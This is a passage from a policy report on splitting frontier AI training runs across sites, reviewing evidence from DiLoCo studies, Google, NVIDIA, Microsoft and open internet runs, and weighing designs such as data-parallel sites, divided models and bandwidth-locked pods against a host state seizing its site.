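In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, to train a model of 550 million parameters with DiLoCo. Eight copies of the model synchronised every 100 steps. After pre-training, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a broad set of tests, compared with 0.207 for the ordinary model. After the later training stages, the ordinary model correctly answered 33% of the questions in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and the DiLoCo model 25%, which is what guessing would give.

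The researchers also took the pre-trained DiLoCo model and ran the later training stages with ordinary synchronisation. It still scored only 25% on MMLU, and it did worse than the full DiLoCo version on mathematics and coding. They conclude that pre-training with DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair. If that were generally true, the ten states would be paying for a model whose defects appeared only when they tried to use it.

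A simpler explanation is that pre-training had already gone wrong. The error after pre-training was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than in the ordinary run. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.045 with the same number of copies and parameters, but they used an interval of 30 and different data. Acker and colleagues took their settings from related studies and reported no search for better ones and no repeat runs. The ordinary model scored only eight points above guessing on MMLU, so a moderate deficit could eliminate that advantage.

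The Decoupled DiLoCo Team responded directly to this study. It pre-trained three models of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, then gave all three the same further training. One was pre-trained with ordinary data parallelism, one with eight learners, and one with eight learners and many simulated breakdowns.

| Test after later training | Ordinary | Eight learners | Eight learners with breakdowns |
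|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU-lite (several languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

No scores collapsed, though both DiLoCo models did about three points worse on the harder exam questions. Both did considerably better on mathematics, but their scores there differed by seven points, which shows how much such scores can vary. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team agrees with Acker and colleagues that later training doesn't close a gap that exists after pre-training, so the pre-training has to be as good as ordinary training.

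The team's tests before later training also show a small weakness. The DiLoCo models matched the ordinary ones on text but scored lower on images, by 2.1 points at 5 billion parameters and 0.9 points at 9 billion. More data seems to help. A DiLoCo model with 2 billion parameters was slightly behind on both kinds of test when trained on 26 billion tokens, and slightly ahead on both when trained on 1.3 trillion. A frontier run uses far more data than either, which is a reason for optimism about the ten states' model.

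### The distance to a frontier run

The largest of these controlled tests with published quality figures for both training methods is Google's, which trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The ten states' run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is roughly 17,000 times larger than that, and even the treaty drafts' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is more than 30 times larger. Companies and volunteer networks have trained bigger models across several sites, but measuring the loss in quality requires training the same model again in the ordinary way, which doubles the cost.

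The most favourable results come from Google, whose researchers invented the method and have spent years tuning it. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues provide some outside support, finding that with four copies, plain DiLoCo's extra error fell from 0.9% at 134 million parameters to zero at 500 million. They were promoting a competing variant, so they had no reason to favour the original. Outside tests with eight or more copies are less favourable, partly because their settings were untuned. The engineers in a pool of ten states may start with skills closer to those of the outside researchers than to Google's.

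If the ten states can get the cables, they should probably still synchronise after every step, which adds about 4.4% to their run. Based on the measured figures, ten DiLoCo copies might need a quarter to a half more compute to reach the same quality, unless the trend towards smaller losses continues over four more orders of magnitude. If the copies needed 30% more compute, the states' delay factor would fall from 10 to about 7.7.

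They may not need ten copies, however, because sites that are close together could synchronise after every step and act as one copy. If five of the ten states were in Europe and five in North America, each group could use a ring of about 3,000 km with links of 200 terabits per second. Synchronising within each group would add about 3.5% to the run, and only two copies would have to synchronise across the ocean. Using two copies has barely reduced quality in these tests. Each host state would still have only a tenth of the chips.

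The same arrangement would matter even more for a pool of 500 sites. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, 500 separate copies would need about 3.4 times the compute of a centralised run, while eight regional groups of about 60 sites each would need about 1.5 times. Nobody has published a controlled test of this arrangement at this scale, and it works only where each region has enough fast fibre. But it means that the extra compute required by a low site limit depends less on the number of sites than on how many groups of them have to train separately.

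## Large training runs already split among sites

Google has trained its largest models in several data centres at once since at least 2023, synchronising after every step. Each regional group of sites in the ten states' pool would have to do much the same. To train Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, Google linked SuperPods, which are groups of 4,096 of its own TPU chips. It split the model only within a SuperPod, where the links are fastest, and used data parallelism between SuperPods in different data centres. Google's network was fast enough for this, according to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

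Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with newer chips in pods of 8,960. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Without new recovery software, the job would have waited ten minutes or more each time for working machines. At three interruptions an hour, those waits would have taken up half the run. With the new software, the run paused for tens of seconds, then continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of normal speed until the failed ones returned.

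Chips also sometimes produce wrong results without warning. The software repeated any step that looked suspicious and compared the results chip by chip, which usually identified a faulty chip within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault.

The usual measure of these losses is goodput, the share of a system's normal training speed that remains after failures and recovery. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, give 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the first Gemini, which ran at a smaller scale. The 93% looks slightly high. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or steps that engineers later undid, which leaves about 89% of the time for steps that advanced the model.

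None of these figures measures the loss from splitting a run among sites. The Gemini Team attributes all the lost time to failures and recovery, so any slowdown from the links between data centres would be counted within the 93.4%. Google gives no figure for the same run in a single building.

It doesn't disclose the number of data centres or the distances either. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 used two to 20 pods in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus at New Albany, Ohio. The guess assumes a run of 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and twice the 8-bit speed that Jouppi and colleagues list for that chip. At the lower speed, the run needs about 5 to 47 pods, or 20,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. The ten states' pool of 145,000 falls within that range, so Google may already have trained one model in several buildings with about as many chips as the states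 would use. But if those buildings were neighbours, a government could have seized them all in one action, and they would count as a single site.

Google can also train across longer distances. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes Google software called MegaScaler that runs one synchronous job over several campuses in a region. Google had three sites around Omaha, about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Patel and colleagues expected all four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Light covers 80 km of fibre in 0.4 milliseconds, so latency would hardly matter there.

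When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model across several data centres, but gave no distances or efficiency figures. Five months earlier, Patel and colleagues had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect very large campuses across the whole United States for training runs.

### Links of about a thousand kilometres

NVIDIA has published the clearest public measurement of how much training slows when it is split over a long distance. In 2025, its engineers trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number of chips divided equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

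The engineers used data parallelism between the cities and synchronised gradients in three stages. First, the chips in each data centre added up their gradients, so that each chip held the local total for one slice of the model. Next, the two data centres exchanged these totals and added them together. Finally, each data centre shared the combined totals with all its chips. Each city therefore sent one combined gradient over the long link, however many copies of the model it was training. The software also cut the gradient into chunks and sent them while the chips were still computing.

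A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from one data centre to the other and back, about twice as long as expected for 1,000 km of fibre. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delay. If the ten states' 30,000 km ring also had twice the expected latency, each 17-second step would take 0.15 seconds longer, an increase of less than 1%.

A speed of 96% means a splitting loss of about 4%, close to the 4.4% calculated for the ten states. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test had two sites instead of ten, about a fiftieth of the chips, and a model about a twentieth of the size. NVIDIA doesn't give the link's capacity or the batch size, and nobody can work out how the loss would grow in a larger run without them. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells chips and network equipment to customers who want to train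 this way.

Microsoft has linked two much larger sites over a similar distance. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and has a dedicated fibre connection to a sister site in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). More sites will join them. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", and the company expects the sites together to finish in weeks what would otherwise take months.

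Microsoft has not named a model it trained this way or given an efficiency figure. The network would be useful even if no single pre-training run crossed it, because Microsoft can also use it to assign different kinds of work to different sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Microsoft has a great deal at stake, and its spending on the network shows that it expects training across distant sites to work well enough to be worth the money, but not yet how well such training works.

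Training can be split between sites even though distances within a single building affect performance, which is why Microsoft's engineers put the Fairwater racks on two storeys to shorten the cables between them. Short cables matter most for tensor parallelism, which can stay inside each building. Data parallelism between the sites could easily tolerate a one-way delay of about 6 milliseconds.

### Google's disclosure of 2026

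Google has since described a run over much slower links. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported training a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, with 2 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them. The gradient of a model that size is 192 gigabits at two bytes per number, so sending it once over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds. This explains why conventional synchronisation was more than 20 times slower. Google doesn't say how far apart the regions were.

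Douillard calls the method practical for "production-level, fully distributed pre-training". This run gives limited support for that claim, because its model was about 600 times smaller than the ten states' model. The team had only about a thousand physical chips and simulated larger numbers of them.

One comparison in the announcement also overstates the new method's advantage. It gives a goodput of 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 27% for ordinary data parallelism when hardware fails often. The 27% is for a job that stops whenever a chip fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives 58% for a job that can continue with fewer chips, as Gemini 2.5 did. That leaves an advantage of 30 percentage points, which is still large but about half what the announcement suggests.

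The same team tested adding extra chips for part of a run. A small model trained on four groups of chips, while up to 12 more groups joined and left to imitate a daily cycle. With all 12, Decoupled DiLoCo finished the same amount of training in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism. When only one group joined, ordinary data parallelism became 7% slower, because reorganising the job took more time than the extra chips saved. Test scores hardly changed. States that wanted to lend the pool their spare chips at night would therefore have reason to choose Decoupled DiLoCo.

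| Run or link | Sites | Distance | Synchronisation | Published efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Several data centres | Undisclosed | Every step | Goodput of 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Several data centres | Undisclosed | Every step | Goodput of 93% |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Several data centres | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| NVIDIA's test, 2025 | 2 | About 1,000 km | Every step | 96% of single-site speed |
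| Fairwater link, 2025 | 2, with more planned | About 1,100 km | Undisclosed | None |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter run, 2026 | 4 regions | Undisclosed | Rarely, in fragments | Over 20 times faster than conventional training on the same links |

### Runs by open groups over the internet

Several small companies have trained models over ordinary internet connections, using chips that belong to many owners. The best documented example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect. It was trained on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The participants used DiLoCo with 100 steps between synchronisations and sent 8-bit numbers. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for seven, so the chips were idle for about 16% of the run.

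In Epoch AI's December 2025 survey, the other two runs in the top three were Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter model and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model by Nous Research. Epoch AI doesn't list how many tokens either was trained on, but a 40-billion-parameter model reaches 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the top of the range for the three runs, after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Pluralis used pipeline parallelism and compressed the values passing between layers by a factor of up to 100. Nobody has tried this at a scale close to what the ten states would need.

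INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller conventional model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. This single comparison suggests that training over the internet did not waste most of the compute, though the two models had different data and designs.

If Epoch AI's growth rates for both kinds of training have held since then, the gap between these runs and the frontier shrank from a thousandfold to roughly 350-fold by October 2026. The gap in computing speed was already smaller. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's Atlanta site at 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times as fast.

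For the treaty drafts, Templar's speed matters more than its distance from the frontier. A network that sustained this speed would reach the drafts' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. Existing techniques could also allow larger training runs, though Epoch AI expects that not all of them will work together at scale. It calculates that heavier compression alone would have let the makers of INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times larger over the same connections, using 64 times the compute, or almost 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

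Prime Intellect's business is distributed training, but when it wanted a stronger model, it ran its next large project, INTELLECT-3, conventionally at a single site.

### Reinforcement learning

INTELLECT-3 was mainly a project to train an existing model further, and it relied on reinforcement learning, which seems to be the easiest part of training to divide among sites. Many machines each receive a copy of the model and generate attempts at problems, such as those in mathematics or programming. A program scores each attempt against others at the same problem. A smaller group of chips then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and sends the new weights (the model's parameters) back to the generating machines.

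The generating machines receive weights and return text and scores, and they never have to exchange anything with each other. They can also use an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind the newest, so they can keep generating while new weights are on the way. Pre-training that synchronises at every step can't tolerate that delay.

Generating the attempts also takes more chip-hours than the backward pass, which calculates the update. The backward pass requires about twice as much arithmetic, but a model generates text one token at a time, and its chips spend most of that time fetching parameters from memory.

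The largest test over the internet that Epoch AI found was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts used to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters. These machines used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, partly because Prime Intellect discarded every group of attempts with identical scores, which gave the model nothing to learn from. A developer with one fast data centre might accept a lower ratio of generating to updating compute.

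At INTELLECT-2's ratio, eight of the ten states' sites would generate attempts and two would update the model. Each new version of the states' 7.3-trillion-parameter model takes up 14.6 terabytes at two bytes per number. Sending it over a leased line of 100 gigabits per second takes nearly 20 minutes, which may be too slow. One of Anjana's fibre pairs, at 20 terabits per second, can carry it in about 6 seconds. The attempts are much smaller, at about 4 gigabytes per billion tokens, which the leased line can carry in a third of a second.

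How much this helps depends on reinforcement learning's share of training, which developers don't publish. The Gemini Team reports that it increased the share for Gemini 2.5 but gives no figure. Epoch AI is no more precise about its ten-gigawatt run, expecting the share to be "much of this compute". Suppose reinforcement learning takes half of the ten states' compute, and generation takes four-fifths of that half. Then 40% of the job can be split among sites with almost no loss. If the states synchronise the rest at every step, their splitting loss falls from 4.4% to about 2.6%. If they use DiLoCo for pre-training and need 30% more compute there, the whole job needs only 15% more.

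A state that seized a site would also benefit. Generating sites need the latest weights, so every host has a nearly current copy of the model throughout this phase. (Prime Intellect has generated synthetic data with a model's layers spread over several machines. Spreading the layers over several sites would avoid giving each host a full copy, but the sites would have to exchange data for every token.) The state could also use other chips in the country, including scattered ones in universities and offices. These would be nearly useless for pre-training, but generation doesn't need fast links between chips. Counting only the chips at large sites would therefore overestimate how long the state needs.

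### Why companies still build very large campuses

Companies have mostly concentrated their chips at large sites, even though the distance between sites makes little difference to training. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI, xAI was planning to expand its Colossus site in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to grow from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. The developer Crusoe said that its 1.8-gigawatt project in Wyoming could eventually reach 10 gigawatts. In December 2025, the largest data centres had about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, twice the ten states' pool.

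These decisions would be bad news for the ten states if large runs worked poorly across distant sites, which companies may know from private experience. Patel and colleagues report that AI developers have almost stopped publishing how they keep very large runs going through failures, because the methods are valuable. A company that lost a fifth of its speed in a split run would also have little reason to disclose it.

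Public evidence suggests a smaller problem. Google has trained at least two generations of its best models across several data centres, and it probably wouldn't have done so again if the first attempt had gone badly. It still synchronised at every step for Gemini 2.5, although Patel and colleagues had expected in 2024 that developers would move away from this as runs grew. Either the links between its data centres were good enough or the sites were close together, but public information doesn't show which.

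The size of a campus is also weak evidence of the size of its largest job, because companies use their campuses to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train new models. Microsoft's Fairwater network, for example, supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own research team and the Copilot assistant. Jouppi and colleagues describe jobs on 2,048 chips as popular on Google's newest training system, although a full pod has 9,216 chips. A full pod equals about 21,500 H100s, so a site limit of 14,500 H100s would rule out a full pod but leave room for three 2,048-chip jobs.

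Companies prefer to train at one site largely because it is convenient. Permits are simpler, and engineers are freer to adopt new training methods and can move chips between jobs without considering which city the chips are in. These reasons hold even if splitting a run slows it only slightly. A company that expects to lose 4% of its speed and gain nothing in return has enough reason not to split.

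A single campus is faster to build only while the local grid can supply it. John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Generating the power on site would not easily solve the problem, since Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of its own off-grid supply. Even the strongest American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

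Microsoft says the second Fairwater site is so far from the first because of land and power, and describes the separation as now necessary. Epoch AI expects other companies to do the same, building single sites of up to about a gigawatt and splitting runs once they need more than 10 gigawatts. Companies seem to regard splitting as a nuisance they will accept when they run out of power.

The ten states' pool draws only about 160 megawatts. No company would divide a pool that small among ten sites, so commercial practice is unlikely to provide a direct test of that arrangement.

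Existing campuses, like Europe's planned Gigafactories, would also be poorly suited to a pool because a single one could do a large training run alone. Microsoft's Atlanta site could repeat a run the size of Grok 4 in 19 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the site's speed.

### One owner and no hostile host

In each of the company runs, one organisation directed all the work. In the Gemini 2.5 run, a single program with a view of the entire system controlled every chip. In NVIDIA's test, both data centres belonged to Oracle's cloud service. All the sites with known locations were in the United States, so one government could have seized them all. If the ten states used a single control program like Google's, the country that hosted it could halt or change the sanctioned job without physical access to the chips elsewhere.

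The recovery software is also designed only for accidental failures. Google's system drops a group of chips when it breaks and restores it after repair. A host government could keep its site running but deliberately send slightly wrong gradients, with errors too small to make a training step look suspicious. Google's check for faulty chips might miss these errors, because it repeats only the steps that look suspicious.

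Open groups have more experience with unreliable partners, since their participants are often strangers who join and leave during a run. Epoch AI considers trust and coordination a real difficulty for these networks but doesn't expect it to ultimately stop their growth. The networks can lose almost any single participant with little effect, an advantage the ten states would lack. Losing one machine in 800 barely affects INTELLECT-2, but a state that left the pool would take a tenth of the chips and a full copy of the model, and it would cut the ring that carries everyone else's gradients.

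## Designs that allow large jobs only across sites

Companies split training runs across sites to train faster or get more electricity, but most of their sites could also have trained a large model alone. If the members of a pool want large jobs to run only when several states take part, they have to deny each host something such a job needs. They could limit the number of chips at each site and join the sites with data parallelism, give each site only some of the model's layers, or lock the fast links between chips until several states agree to open them.

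We can test all three on the ten states' run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As before, each site has 14,500 H100-equivalents, and the model has 7.3 trillion parameters.

### A full copy at every site

The simplest design joins small sites by data parallelism, which Google has already used to train its largest models across data centres. If the sites synchronise after every step, the sanctioned job loses about 4%. A host that seizes its site gets a tenth of the chips and needs 1,000 days to repeat the run.

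Each site also gets a full copy of the model, up to date to the last step, so with ten sites there are ten places to steal it from instead of one. If each site had a 1% chance of having its copy stolen during the run, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with ten sites and 38% with 48, the most that the memory bound allows. A lower site limit therefore makes the chips safer but the model easier to steal, so members who worry only about the finished model should prefer a single site.

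Copying the model is easy, because its 14.6 terabytes fit on one large hard drive. Some developers guard against remote theft by limiting how much data can leave a building. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) mentions that Anthropic does this. The ten states could hardly do the same during training, because training requires every site to send out a gradient as large as the model every 17 seconds.

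Forethought proposes to encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and to give each founding member a part. Decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of them, or six of the nine countries on its list. But chips need the unencrypted weights to train or run a model, so this protects the model only while it is in storage. Cryptography can in principle also protect a model in use, but Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, judge that such methods need far too much computation or communication at large scale.

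Nvidia's H100 has weaker security features, meant for customers who share a cloud data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed controls, cites a RAND finding that these features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. Members would fear physical attack in particular, because the host government has possession of the chips.

Inspectors would have to count the chips, confirm that each site ran only the sanctioned job, and account for every copy of the weights. Counting the chips is easy, and Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use today. Accounting for the copies is much harder, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't look for something missing as nuclear inspectors can with uranium.

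### A model divided among the sites

If the pool used pipeline parallelism between its ten sites, each site would hold a tenth of the model's layers, and every batch would pass from site to site in slices. A host that seized its site would get a tenth of the model, which is useless by itself.

The traffic across each boundary between sites is

traffic = tokens per step × width × bits per value / time per step

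Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run processes 1.1 billion tokens in a step of 4.8 seconds. If its model is 50,000 values wide, at two bytes per value, 110 terabytes cross each boundary between sites in each direction per step, or roughly 180 terabits per second. A cable like MAREA, which carries 200 terabits per second, could barely handle that. With data parallelism, sending the gradient over the same cable would take 5.8 seconds, which is longer than the whole step. Token values also flow throughout the step, so the chips can keep working while the values travel.

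This traffic depends on how many tokens the pool processes per second, so larger batches do not reduce it. The ten states process a tenth as many tokens per second as Epoch AI's pool. Even with the same width, they would need about 18 terabits per second, which one of Anjana's fibre pairs could carry.

Latency causes more trouble. The last site can't start until the first slice has passed through the nine others, and the step ends only when the last slice has come all the way back. If the slices are equal and the sites take equal time,

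extra time per step = (sites − 1) × (time for one slice + 2 × latency between neighbours)

On a 30,000 km ring, neighbouring sites are 3,000 km apart, and a signal takes 15 milliseconds to travel between them. If each group of chips cuts its share of the batch into 500 slices, each slice takes 34 milliseconds and the pool loses 0.6 seconds per step, or 3.4%. With 100 slices, the loss is about 11%. Epoch AI's run has much shorter steps, so it would lose 7% on the same ring with ten sites and 500 slices. Scher and Thiergart describe the same trade-off, in which data parallelism works better when latency is high and pipeline parallelism when bandwidth is scarce.

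Breakdowns are a problem too, because the run needs every site. If one fails, the other nine are missing a tenth of the model's layers, whereas in a data-parallel run they could carry on. The members could keep spare copies, but if each site also stored its neighbour's layers, every host would hold a fifth of the model, and five hosts together could assemble all of it. Any host could also stop the run by withdrawing, which members who want a veto may see as an advantage.

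The finished model would be slow to use, because it writes one token at a time and each token has to travel around the whole ring, which takes at least 150 milliseconds. A user would get fewer than seven tokens per second and wait over three minutes for a 1,000-word answer. The sites could serve many users at once, so total output need not fall much. Reinforcement learning would be affected more, since a single attempt of 30,000 tokens would take at least 75 minutes. The members would be tempted to put the whole model at one site, which would remove the protection.

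A patient government might also collect the other parts one by one, through spies or from other hosts. Long and colleagues, at Pluralis Research, have a defence against this. They designed it for open networks, where an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until it has seen every part. At intervals, two neighbours choose a random matrix T. One multiplies its outgoing weights V by T, and the other multiplies its incoming weights U by the inverse:

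(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

The model as a whole behaves as before, but a part taken before the change no longer fits a part taken later.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters and found practically no effect on their predictions. The method added 1.6% to training time. An attacker who joined mismatched parts and repaired them by further training needed at least 60% of the tokens that training from scratch would take. For the ten states, that would mean waiting at least 600 days instead of 1,000. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), an earlier account of the idea, requires that extracting a usable model take more compute than training a new one, and the method does not yet meet that standard.

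The method also assumes that an attacker controls a very small share of the machines. But each of the ten hosts controls a tenth of them, and hosts that seized their sites on the same day would have parts that fit together. A pool can at least avoid the rejoining problem by never moving layers from one country to another.

Inspectors would have to make sure that no site gathers the other sites' layers, including those in backups and saved snapshots. They would still have to count chips, because dividing the model does not stop the host from loading a new model onto its 14,500 chips and starting its own 1,000-day training run.

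### Pods with locked links

Locking the links between chips would limit what the hardware can do. Each site would consist of pods, which are small groups of chips with fast links inside and very slow links outside. A pod could run a finished model for users, since only text has to go in and out. Training a large model would require many pods to exchange far more data than the slow links allow.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version of this in 2024, called "Fixed Set". As Ansari describes it, a chip would communicate fast only with a set of preauthorised chips and slowly with all others. H100 chips already have fast links within small groups, but the enforced limit on communication speed outside those groups does not exist yet.

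Scher and Thiergart worked out a version for chips already in use. Special network equipment would have a physical switch with two settings, for example 1 megabit per second and 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors could check the setting in person or by camera without learning anything about the model. The ten states would reserve the fast setting for sanctioned jobs, and several governments would have to approve its use.

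Scher and Thiergart based the slow setting on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in pods of 128 H100s. Training it with ordinary data parallelism needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction per pod, while running it for users needs about 85 kilobytes per second. They estimated that two kinds of existing technique, each of which cuts traffic about 100-fold, could together cut training traffic 10,000-fold. They then chose a limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second), which would slow training about 100-fold even with both techniques.

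If these locks held, a seized site would function only as 113 separate pods. One pod would need about 310 years for the ten states' run and 226 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its memory could hold a model of at most 640 billion parameters for training. If all 113 pods worked together 100 times more slowly than usual, they would need about 270 years for the ten states' run, only slightly less than one pod alone. The ten states would get the same delay as from a 128-chip site limit without having to build 1,100 sites.

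The locks do not protect the model. At one byte per parameter, the ten states' model takes up 7.3 terabytes, so it fits in the 10 terabytes of memory in a pod of 128 H100s. If the sanctioned job used data parallelism, the host could run the stolen model on every pod, because the limits are designed to leave room for that. Members who fear losing both the chips and the model would have to combine locked pods with a divided model and accept the drawbacks of both.

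*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which develops such systems, proposes pods that each consist of one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. A router sends each user's request to a random pod, so that pods can't easily address one another. The brief estimates that training a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the models it assumes the pods serve, would take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time.

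That figure comes from an analysis by an AI model, and Lucid Computing has not yet built the design or tested it against attack. The figure also depends on the pods being much too small for the model. Training a 60-trillion-parameter model takes the memory of 36 to 71 racks, but the ten states' model needs only about nine racks, so the penalty would be smaller. Lucid Computing does not claim this penalty for models that fit in one pod.

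| Proposal | Pod | Limit on traffic outside the pod |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 0.125 megabytes per second |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) | 1 megabyte per second |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 megabytes per second |

The limits differ a thousandfold, partly because Lucid Computing's racks are faster and its limit allows for requests containing many images. Ansari also describes an American government consultation that considered a far looser limit of 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without obstructing legitimate scientific computing.

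### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Aaron Scher at MIRI, built a small working version and published it in July 2026. They used two servers with two A100s each. A program on each server measured the traffic between the servers and raised an alert when that traffic passed a threshold.

Training models across the two servers produced average traffic of about 2 gigabytes per second. Running a language model for users produced about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 200,000 times less. The proposed limit is 1 megabyte per second. Image generation came closest to it, with peaks of 700 kilobytes per second, while text and video generation stayed further below. Training a model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps, cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the monitor still detected the training.

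The experiment supports the basic assumption that training and use look very different when observed from outside a pod, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could not evade the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivially spoofable, because the party under inspection controls the computers that do the measuring. The mechanism may not restrict reinforcement learning or methods that train only some of a model's weights, and it can't prevent training inside a pod. Loading a model also exceeds the limit, so any real system needs a controlled exception.

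The proposed limit would not work for larger machines either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip group running a large DeepSeek model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, so their limit would slow down an honest operator.

### Approval by several states

In the prototype, one party proves its compliance and another checks it. A pool also needs a lock that opens only when, say, seven of the ten states have signed. Ansari found several proposals for such joint control but no prototype, and put it in the lowest of four readiness classes. Nobody has settled who holds the keys, what happens when a state doesn't answer, or how much delay the approvals add.

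A higher signature threshold makes it harder for a group of states to open the links for their own training, but it also lets a smaller group block the sanctioned job. If opening the links takes seven signatures, any seven states can train what they like, and any four can stop the sanctioned job by refusing to sign.

A lock that opens once for the whole job would be of little use, because the ten states' run takes 100 days and a host could seize its site the morning after the links open. Approvals therefore have to expire. A site with open links performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, 5 × 10²³ in a day and 2 × 10²² in an hour. To keep a seized site below the treaty drafts' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the members would have to renew their approval at least every two days. Hourly renewal would limit a seized site further, but a brief communications failure between capitals could then stop the run.

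The size limit would also burden the members' own researchers, who would need signatures for any experiment too large for one pod. Lucid Computing's pods could only answer requests, a restriction the company calls the most burdensome requirement for developers.

Inspectors would have more work than under the other designs, because they would have to check every link, switch and server for undeclared connections and keep monitoring that equipment. Lucid Computing suggests cameras, special enclosures, surprise visits and protection against wireless equipment.

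| | Data-parallel sites | Divided model | Locked pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a host holds after a seizure | 14,500 working chips and the full model | 14,500 working chips and a tenth of the layers | 113 locked pods, and the full model if the job used data parallelism |
| Time to repeat the run | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | About 300 years if the locks hold |
| Loss to the sanctioned job | About 4% | About 3–11%, plus stoppages when any site fails | The loss of whichever method joins the sites, plus delays for approval |
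| What inspectors check | Chips, jobs and copies of the weights | Chips, jobs and whether any site gathers other layers | All of these, plus every link, lock and key |
| What engineers have tested | Company runs under one owner | Protection of the parts, on models of up to 1 billion parameters | Traffic alerts on four chips, without joint approval |

### Better methods weaken the locks

The main objection to locked pods is that the locks work only if groups of chips train poorly together over slow links, which is how the pool needs its distant sites to train. Research that makes the permitted job more efficient over low-bandwidth links also helps anyone who seizes a site to train across its pods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns more generally that distributed training could undermine rules that assume frontier models need large, detectable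 clusters.

The conflict is less direct for the ten states, because they could design their pool without contributing to the research that threatens its locks. Their sites have thousands of chips each and could have links of 20 to 200 terabits per second. A pod has 128 chips and a link of 1 megabit per second, which is at least 20 million times slower. The states' faster links would let them synchronise after every step, so they wouldn't need low-communication methods.

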